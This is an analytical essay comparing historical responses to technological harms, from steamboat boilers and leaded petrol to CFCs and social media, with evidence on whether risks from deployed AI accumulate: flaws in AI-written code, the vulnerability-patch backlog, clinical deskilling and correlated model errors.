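Manufacturers could then design equipment to prevent particular kinds of accident. Pilots used to fly working aircraft into mountains because they didn't know where they were. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) finds that the rate of such accidents was 87% lower for jets with electronic navigation displays and terrain warnings than for the generation before. Accidents in which pilots lost control fell by 91% in the next generation, whose computers stop a pilot from pushing the aircraft beyond safe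 limits. Airbus has an interest in these findings because it sells the aircraft. The equipment probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, since newer jets may also fly for airlines with better training.

The system can still fail badly. US regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX even though a single faulty sensor could make its software repeatedly push the nose down. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The software came under suspicion within weeks of the first crash, but regulators grounded the fleet only after the second.

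The latest accident figures from Boeing and Airbus leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports that IATA is worried that slow investigations are holding back improvements.

Boeing counts 31,716 deaths in accidents involving commercial jets between 1959 and 2025, including people on the ground but excluding Soviet-built and Chinese-built aircraft. That is fewer than die on American roads in a typical year, so learning to make flying safer involved far fewer deaths than learning to make driving safer.

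### Early rules that misfired

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is usually cited as a warning against regulating too soon. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required each to have a crew of three, one of whom walked ahead with a red flag. According to *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, the Act followed heavy lobbying by railways and horse-drawn carriage operators, and Parliament had traction engines (large steam-powered haulage machines) in mind.

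Slow speeds were arguably sensible for a machine weighing several tonnes on a road full of horses, but when the first car arrived in 1888, the law treated it as a traction engine too. Parliament replaced the rules in November 1896 and raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour, as Kyprianou describes on the Open University law school's blog. It had already dropped the red flag in 1878, though someone still had to walk ahead. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) points out that, contrary to legend, the London-to-Brighton run of 1896 marked the new Act and not the end of the flag.

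The rules held back cars in Britain for at most eight years, but they held back steam vehicles for much longer. The car industry recovered quickly, and nearly 400,000 vehicles were in use by 1914, according to *The growth of motor traffic* in Traffic in Towns. The problem was mostly that Parliament took too long to revise the law. A sunset clause would have made it reconsider the law before 1896, perhaps when the first cars appeared.

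US export controls on encryption, which Kapoor and Narayanan use as a warning about AI, did a different kind of damage by leaving foreign customers with poor protection and making American companies maintain two versions of their products. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could usually export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, while American customers could buy versions with 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours with about 250 networked computers.

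US export controls didn't keep strong encryption inside the country. The program PGP spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages to rebuild the program. After court challenges and pressure from industry, the government let companies export most commercial encryption from January 2000.

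The regulation itself added security flaws, and some of them remained 15 years after its repeal. In 2015 researchers discovered that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, because developers had never removed that option from their software.

### How common are false alarms?

Two examples can't show how often early action is a mistake. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner looked for an answer by collecting 88 cases from health and environmental policy in which somebody had alleged a false alarm.

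They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. They took this to mean a confidence of at least 67%. Only four cases met the definition:

- the US vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- limits on the use of radiation to preserve food
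- measures against a disease of maize, the southern corn leaf blight

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks. One was acid rain, which critics had dismissed but did damage sensitive forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where the activity posed some other risk or the remedy created one.

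The review is useful evidence against the idea that most alleged false alarms really were false. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. The count can't establish this, because their list came from people complaining about overreaction and isn't a sample of all precautionary rules. Without the undecided cases and the smaller categories, there are four false alarms and about 29 real risks, which makes the share of false alarms about one in eight, compared with one in 22 for the whole list.

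The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. In a reply published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance objects that the definition counts an alarm only if a regulator acted on it. The Alliance gives the example of the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, in which poor research frightened parents and their children caught dangerous diseases as a result. A rule that is far too strict for a real but modest risk wouldn't count either, which probably excludes the Locomotive Act, since traction engines could hurt people.

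Mistaken precautions can also kill people. Hansen and Tickner studied four such precautions and found that the harm was mainly economic, but the swine flu campaign led to some deaths and took resources away from other health risks.

### What made correction possible

Nobody could overlook an exploding steamboat or a crashed airliner. The harm also came soon after the mistake that caused it, so engineers could change a design and find out within a few years whether the change worked. Newspapers named the victims, and public anger repeatedly pushed Congress to act.

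Finding out why the harm had happened was harder. Everyone knew which boat had exploded, but boiler engineers believed false theories about the cause for decades, and for much of the twentieth century Americans blamed drivers for deaths that better cars would have prevented. People got better at tracing causes by running experiments in a quarry and later by using flight recorders. So the line Narayanan and Kapoor draw between harms that are easy to trace and those that aren't can move. Detailed records of what AI agents do could make some of their failures easier to investigate.

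Each failure was also local. A boiler explosion could destroy one boat and an aircraft crash could kill a few hundred people, but everyone else survived and could learn from it. An epidemic that someone started with a model's help would not stay local.

Governments were slow even under these favourable conditions. They took 28 years to regulate boilers effectively, and cars had been killing Americans for more than 60 years before Congress passed the 1966 law. Most of the delay came from politics and from misunderstanding what caused the accidents, so faster reporting would have solved only part of the problem.

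Boilers, cars and airliners are also a biased sample, because people remember them as technologies that became safe. Hydrogen passenger airships never became safe, and airlines gave them up after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. The data add a deeper bias, because we can plot a century of road deaths only if such deaths are easy to recognise and count, and that also made it possible to reduce them. Lead, asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer did harm for years without producing a comparable record of accidents.

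## Technologies whose harm built up before the response

Boilers and airliners became safer as people investigated accidents and learned from them. When harm builds up slowly and out of sight, there is no accident to investigate, so this learning may not start for decades. Leaded petrol is the clearest case. Experts predicted the harm when it was new, but the United States and Germany only began to restrict it about 50 years later.

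### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted an additive to stop engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that tetraethyl lead worked. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1922 another chemist, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would linger near the ground in busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the chairman of General Motors whether the company had considered this, since tiny daily doses of lead can add up to poisoning. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, although it had no experimental data.

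In October 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey plant that made the lead additive for petrol, and 35 others had severe neurological symptoms. The Surgeon General called a conference for the following May. At the conference, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, thought that 27 months of public use should have been long enough to reveal any poisonings. Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil had set up to make the additive.

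Hayhurst's argument follows the same reasoning as Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which each year without a disaster makes society more confident that a technology is safe. The argument failed because low-level lead poisoning has no obvious symptoms, so 27 months without apparent harm were weak evidence of safety.

The conference asked for an expert report by January if possible. Howell, Chesley and colleagues based their *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General* (1926) on a seven-month study of 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. They found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might lead to chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next 40 years the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors conducted and paid for all the research on the additive.

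Much of that research came from the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was a natural and harmless part of the body. When critics objected to this comparison, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. But the farmers' food and utensils contained lead, so he still had no unexposed group.

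The geochemist Clair Patterson used Greenland ice, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies to find a better baseline for lead. In 1965 he argued that people typically carried far more lead than the natural level. He and his colleagues estimated that people carried about 600 times as much as their pre-industrial ancestors. The Public Health Service didn't renew its long-standing contract with him, and the American Petroleum Institute ended another.

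Alcohol was a known alternative to lead. In 1921 Midgley himself drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol and praised the fuel. He thought alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, which was a real commercial objection, but by 1925 about two dozen other countries routinely used additives other than lead, mostly alcohol. That year he and his boss told the public that scientists knew of no alternative to lead. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, argues that executives made this false claim to protect their profits. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising the safety of leaded petrol.

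Germany limited the lead in petrol in 1972, and the US issued its rules in 1973. Better science and a change in the car industry's interests both helped. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, now needed people to stop using it. The remaining producers kept opposing the restrictions. In one advertisement, the industry claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the government estimated 30,000.

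Once governments acted, some of the accumulated lead disappeared quickly, though lead in the soil will remain for centuries. The average level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Needleman and Gee cite an estimate that this fall raised the average IQ of American children by five or six points. If that is about right, earlier children had lost roughly as much, and most of the damage lead does to a child's brain is permanent.

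Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in July 2021, 99 years after Clark's warning. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending its use worldwide will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion a year. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, led a 19-year campaign against leaded petrol, so its estimates may not be impartial.

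### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported on the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898. In 1906 a doctor told a British government committee about a patient who said that nine fellow asbestos workers had died. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* says that nobody checked the claim or examined the surviving workers, and that the doctor mistook a lack of evidence of harm for evidence that there was no harm. Also in 1906, a French report recorded 50 deaths among women in an asbestos textile factory.

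Britain introduced asbestos regulations in 1931, 33 years after Deane's warning. By then four-fifths of workers with 20 years' exposure had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Imperial College London's *The Asbestos Story* (2018) says the rules reduced the dust enough that workers in one factory could see the clock on the wall for the first time. *Too little too late*, a history of the regulations, reports that historians broadly agree the rules came long after people understood the hazard.

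The rules did little for people outside the factories, such as the builders who cut asbestos boards. Britain banned asbestos completely only in 1999, 101 years after the first warning. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced a ban on ongoing uses in March 2024, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*

Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer that appears decades after exposure. *Asbestos as an example for the long duration for a fight*, a timeline of the campaign for a ban, puts a country's peak in cases 50 to 60 years after its peak in imports. Imports to the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s, so cases there would peak between about 2025 and 2035. The timeline also repeats an older forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the EU over 35 years, all from past exposure.

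When the delay is this long, even a government that bans a product as soon as it hurts somebody acts too late. Suppose the use of a material doubles every ten years and the disease it causes takes 40 years to appear. When the first patients fall ill, people are using 16 times as much of the material as when those patients breathed it in. If the government bans it that day, deaths will keep rising for another 40 years, and just over half of the deaths in that period will come from exposure in the last decade before the ban.

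Asbestos is also still in many buildings. In Prospect, a writer who cared for their father, a former accountant with mesothelioma, lists cement, floor tiles, brake linings and mattresses among the products that contained asbestos.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Midgley also invented the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that companies later used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The US banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had convincingly measured a loss of ozone.

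In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which the World Meteorological Organization describes as a framework for research, observation and scientific assessment. It set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987, 13 years after the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cut production. Winter and Bullock want a similar sequence for AI, in which governments build the means to measure a danger before they agree on costly controls.

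The original protocol required wealthy countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. This was too weak, because CFCs last so long that halving emissions didn't stop the amount in the atmosphere from growing. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of a gas that breaks down at 1% a year, roughly the rate for one of the most common CFCs, and factories release five units a year. The total rises by four units in the first year. If factories halve their releases, it still rises by 1.5. If they stop completely, it falls by 1% a year and takes about 69 years to halve. Governments strengthened the treaty in the 1990s until it required wealthy countries to end nearly all CFC production.

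Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. These dates come from the 2022 assessment, and the US agency NOAA scheduled the next one for 31 December 2026. Even after an unusually fast response, the Antarctic ozone layer is expected to take nearly 80 years from the 1987 Montreal Protocol to recover.

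Recovery is also uneven. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone loss more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average, partly because of warm spells in the stratosphere. *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026), a Portuguese-language article, reports that a year later the air was much colder and the hole was about 5 million square kilometres larger than usual for the season. Scientists can infer little about the trend from either year, even for a chemical whose effects they understand well.

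Few companies made CFCs, and substitutes were available. People usually cite these facts to explain the fast response, but both were also true of leaded petrol. Differences between companies probably don't explain much either, since DuPont helped to make both products.

One difference was whether the manufacturer could profit from the substitute. Anyone could distil alcohol, so replacing lead with it would have ended Ethyl's business. DuPont opposed limits on CFCs for years, but it had the expertise to make the replacements and could expect to sell them. It endorsed international limits in 1986.

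Independent measurements also mattered. Swiss scientists had been recording ozone levels since 1926, before companies sold CFCs, and British scientists had measured ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s. When ozone fell, these records made it hard to claim that the low level was natural. Kehoe had made that claim about lead in people's blood.

### Social media

Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes. In 2017 the psychologist Jean Twenge argued that smartphones and social media had caused a rise in depression among American teenagers. Jonathan Haidt made a similar case in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Another psychologist, Candice Odgers, replied that the studies mostly show small or mixed associations and that unhappy teenagers may simply use social media more.

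In their paper on accumulative AI risks, Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which wellbeing rose with social media use for some, fell for others and barely changed for the rest. An average effect near zero can therefore hide serious harm to a minority. These differences could also mean that a general restriction would hurt some of the teenagers it was meant to help, which was never a concern with lead.

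For a long time, the main age limit on social media was a side effect of privacy law. A 1998 US law restricted collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, so platforms set a minimum age of 13 and mostly trusted the birth date a child typed in. The European Union passed its Digital Services Act in 2022 and Britain its Online Safety Act in 2023, almost two decades after Facebook started.

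Australia went further, and since 10 December 2025 has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) gives the maximum fine as A$49.5 million, which the government plans to double. If Twenge's warning counts as the first credible one, the limit came eight years later. It is still unclear whether the limit counts as an effective measure.

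The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares children aged 10 to 15 just before the limit took effect and about three months afterwards:

| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who say most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

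The share of children using the platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children reported little or no change in wellbeing. The main analysis covered 803 children, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. The limit applied to every child in the country at once, so there was no comparable group without it.

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study of 408 adolescents, in which more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, to whom the ban didn't apply. The ban may have had a small effect, but the sample is too small to be sure.

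So far these results mostly show how well the platforms enforced the limit. Half of the children who kept an account said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age. Social Media Today reports that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The number of children who lost access may be smaller, because a child can have several accounts and open new ones. The Spokesman-Review's *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban* reports that by late July regulators were investigating five platforms, and Reddit was in the High Court challenging its inclusion in the ban.

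The change in what children believe about their friends may matter most. Teenagers join a platform largely because their friends are on it, so a small decline in use could lead to a larger one. The decline could also fade as children learn to get around the age checks. The commissioner plans further surveys in late 2026 and late 2027, but two years is a short time to judge effects on adult life. A government can repeal an age limit that doesn't work, but nobody yet knows how much it matters that teenagers can't repeat the years it affected.

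### Comparing the cases

| Technology | Was the harm visible? | Years from warning to response | Did it persist after use stopped? | Producers | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Yes, at once | 28, from the first bill in Congress to a law that worked | No | Many | Safer boilers and pumps |
| Cars | Deaths yes, design faults less so | More than 60, from early deaths to federal standards | No | A few large ones by 1966 | Safer cars |
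| Airliners | Yes, at once | Months, for the Comet and the 737 MAX | No | Few | Redesigned aircraft |
| Leaded petrol | No | 50 | Yes, for centuries in soil | Few | Known by 1921, but producers denied it |
| Asbestos | Only after years or decades | 33 to British factory rules, 101 to a British ban | Yes, for 50 years or more | Several large firms, with many users | Available for more uses over time |
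| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Only to instruments | 13 | Yes, until about 2066 | Few | Developed within years |
| Social media | Disputed | 8 or more | Unknown | A few large platforms | Messaging and games, for some uses |

Even visible harms, such as those from boilers and cars, didn't always get a fast response. The most consistent difference between technologies was whether the harm continued after the response. A boiler stopped being dangerous once engineers fixed it, but lead, asbestos and CFCs went on doing harm long after governments acted. Lasting harm makes a response more urgent, because each year of waiting adds harm that no later rule can remove.

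Different uses of AI resemble different rows of this table. An AI agent breaking into a company's computers is like a boiler explosion, in that the victim will often notice and investigators can look for the culprit. The similarity ends if the agent can spread to other computers. A faulty diagnostic tool is more like a badly designed car, because it harms patients one at a time and somebody has to collect the cases before the pattern is clear.

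Like asbestos disease, the loss of professional skill could appear long after its cause. A law firm that stops training junior staff in 2026, because AI does their work, may not run short of experienced lawyers until the 2040s. By then, it and any other firm that made the same choice would have missed many years of training. Published model weights are more like CFCs already in the air because they can't be recalled, although old models, unlike CFCs, may matter less as defences improve.

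Chatbots that people use for advice or company seem closest to social media and, in one respect, to lead. Kehoe couldn't find anyone without lead in their body. If nearly everyone comes to rely on AI, researchers will have similar trouble finding people whose judgement and skills developed without it, and they will have no equivalent of the Greenland ice as a record of earlier levels. Measuring people's judgement and skills now costs little, and it is one of the few responses that will almost certainly become impossible later. That is a good reason to do it soon, even for someone who expects chatbots to prove harmless.

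Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, which should make a response easier, as it did with CFCs. Whether they would profit from a safer substitute depends on the harm. A company could sell a chatbot that flatters people less, if customers didn't leave for one that flattered them more. If governments decided that general-purpose models were too dangerous, it is harder to see what the company could sell instead.

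Seven cases can't establish a general rule. Even if each of the table's five features could take only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and these cases cover at most seven. The cases also aren't independent, because Midgley and DuPont appear in two of them, and by the 1980s governments had already learned from the fight over lead. The European Environment Agency included leaded petrol and asbestos in a collection about late responses, so late responses are to be expected in those two cases.

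A single case can still disprove a general claim. Leaded petrol shows that an early warning and a known alternative may not be enough to prevent harm, and the Montreal Protocol shows that governments can limit a harm that is still building up. The table can't show how often harm builds up without anyone ever finding the cause, because it would not include such cases.

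## Whether risk from deployed AI is building up: the measurements

Leaded petrol had been on sale for about 40 years before anyone had a good estimate of how much lead people would naturally carry. Researchers have begun to study deployed AI much sooner. But most of their studies measure something only once, which can't show whether a risk is building up. Showing that requires measuring the same thing at least twice, or measuring both what people add and what they remove. The best measurements of this kind concern software.

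### New flaws in AI-written code

Estimates of how often AI writes insecure code vary widely. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, examined 7,703 files with a label crediting an AI tool, all from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 12% had an identifiable vulnerability. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked three chatbots for automation scripts that a non-expert might use at work, and found exploitable flaws in every script. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45% of AI code samples failed security tests and newer, larger models did no better.

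Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers examined. In 39% of Schreiber and Tippe's files, people had used AI to write documentation, where security mistakes are unlikely. Kahn and Hastings relied on another AI model, Claude Code, to find the flaws, and it may have reported some that weren't there.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked what happens to such flaws over time, which none of the figures above measure. They collected 302,579 code changes labelled as the work of one of five AI assistants, from 6,299 public projects. They ran automated checking tools on the code before and after each change, then checked whether each new problem was still in the latest version of the project.

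The AI changes introduced 484,366 problems. About 89% were untidy code that is hard to maintain, and the AI changes removed slightly more such code than they added. But they also introduced 22,687 security problems, about 1.5 for every one they fixed.

The number of surviving problems of all kinds rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. Liu and colleagues' figures also allow a comparison by age:

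| Age of the AI change | Number of changes | New problems per change | Share of problems still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 17,612 | 1.2 | 22.8% |
| 6–9 months | 56,955 | 1.6 | 19.4% |
| 3–6 months | 79,986 | 1.4 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 147,979 | 1.6 | 21.3% |

The stock of problems grew mainly because the number of changes developers made with AI rose steeply. The number of new problems per change rose only slightly.

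The last column is more worrying, because about a fifth to a quarter of problems survive at every age. If developers removed a constant share of the stock each month, fewer old problems would survive than new ones. Developers seem to fix most problems within weeks and then leave the rest alone. If 100 problems arrive each year and developers never fix 22 of them, the stock grows by 22 a year indefinitely, even if AI keeps writing code at its current rate. The simple stock model underestimates this growth because it assumes that every problem has the same chance of repair each year. The evidence is limited, though, because the age groups cover little more than a year and projects that adopted AI early may differ from the rest.

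When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the problems were real. Some of the security problems are risky coding practices that attackers can't exploit yet. Liu and colleagues have shown that problems introduced by AI are accumulating in public projects. It is plausible that AI has made these projects less safe, but people also write insecure code, so we can't tell without the same figures for human-written code.

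AI can also add flaws by adding other people's code. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a survey of 308 security practitioners, in which 60% said AI tools had increased the number of outside components in their software and 16% said the opposite. In the same survey, 58% said they were releasing code faster than security reviewers could check it. The most common reason for delaying fixes was fear of breaking something, followed by lack of time. The survey measured opinions rather than counting flaws, and the author runs a company that helped sponsor it.

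The known damage is still small. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech project that had traced 74 publicly listed vulnerabilities to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026. By comparison, an IBM executive expected about 66,000 new listings from all sources in 2026, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. The true number from AI is probably much higher than 74, because AI-written code often has no sign that AI wrote it.

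### Old flaws that AI finds

AI also finds flaws that people wrote years ago. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. It reports what it finds to the maintainers and publishes the totals. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the May figures on a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

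| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with a reported flaw | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, the total reported rose by about 149 a week and the total patched by about 23. The first figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from the November total (*About this dashboard*, 2026). But 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. Security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they checked.

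Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for not releasing more detail. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had given three explanations for the low number in May. Many reports were recent, and maintainers usually have 90 days before details become public. Some maintainers release patches without announcing them. Many are also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

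The first explanation no longer applies to the May reports, because their 90 days ended in August. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still lack a known patch in November. Some of the unpatched flaws may have been duplicates, or flaws that the maintainers saw no need to fix.

The shortage is mostly of skilled people. OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption project, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Only about one in ten reports over the past year led to a published vulnerability, but engineers had to investigate all of them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has complained that different researchers use the same AI tools and report the same flaws.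 Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* describes several industry groups formed in 2026 to help maintainers with repairs.

The growing backlog means that more flaws are known but not yet fixed. It does not mean that the code contains more flaws, since Anthropic's search adds none and every good patch removes one.

Risk can rise even as the number of flaws falls, because attackers can also use AI to find flaws. In the first stock example, 200 flaws produced a hazard rate of about 1% a year. Suppose repairs reduce the number to 150, but AI makes attackers three times as likely to find and use each one. The hazard rate would then rise to about 2.25% a year.

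So far there is no clear sign of this at the largest companies. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the Glasswing companies mainly with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's rules excluded from access. The Glasswing companies more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and they fixed flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

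That fall overstates the improvement, since the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. Mosk's result is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers much, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Anthropic also chose which companies got access, and Mosk can't observe undiscovered flaws or whether users installed the fixes.

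Companies without access to Mythos may have benefited indirectly, through independent researchers turning to their code. These researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, couldn't use Mythos either and faced new competition from the Glasswing companies' own staff. A researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

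A patch works only once people install it. Kumari, in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, cites a study in which companies took 358 days to deal with half of the flaws in their third-party components. At that rate, they remove about half of the stock of flaws each year, the same share as in the simplest stock example. New vulnerability listings have grown fourfold in seven years, or about 22% a year. If both rates continued, the stock at a typical company would eventually grow by about 22% a year too. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different sources.

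*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion with a mathematical model and recommends automating repairs as well as discovery. That seems feasible where companies control their own code. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Known, unrepaired flaws have therefore accumulated in the open-source projects that Anthropic searches, but the trend in the total number of software flaws, including those nobody has found, is unknown.

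### Lost skill

The best-known evidence that AI weakens professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied how well doctors performed without this help after they had got used to it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of about 60 per 1,000.

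The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or patients. Patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas. The season or some other change at the centres could also have affected the result. The result held after statistical adjustment for several other factors, but the adjustment could not account for every possible difference.

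A later study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The outcome was slightly different, the share of patients with at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more:

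| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did no better or worse at the end than at the beginning. The experienced doctors' results barely changed at any stage.

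The Norwegian study was planned in advance and followed the same doctors throughout, which makes it stronger in some ways, but it was small. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, not far from the Polish result. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer after losing the AI, so their individual results mean little.

Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI during a period when their centres were routinely using it. The Norwegian doctors stopped using it, and those in the experienced group did an average of 174 colonoscopies each without it. If skill fades with disuse and returns with practice, the Norwegian doctors may have had time to regain it. In that case, regular work without AI would be an effective way to remove this risk.

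Neither study measured doctors again after several years of AI use, which a test of accumulation would require. Nor did either include doctors who had trained with AI from the start. The Norwegian beginners had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study started. A growing loss of skill is plausible as more people work with AI, but these studies don't settle whether any skill is lost, and they cover only one task in one profession.

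### Shared failure

If many organisations use the same model, they can all fail at once, as in the example of the hundred hospitals. Buying from different companies should reduce this danger, but only if their models make different mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349. In the first collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would produce agreement a third of the time. In the second collection, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

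Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Two students who had never met would also agree on their errors more than a third of the time. Even so, buying from a second company seems to help only a little. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies.

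*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar in legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, far more than independent errors would produce. At least one model was right on the other 98.4%, but it is hard to know which one to believe.

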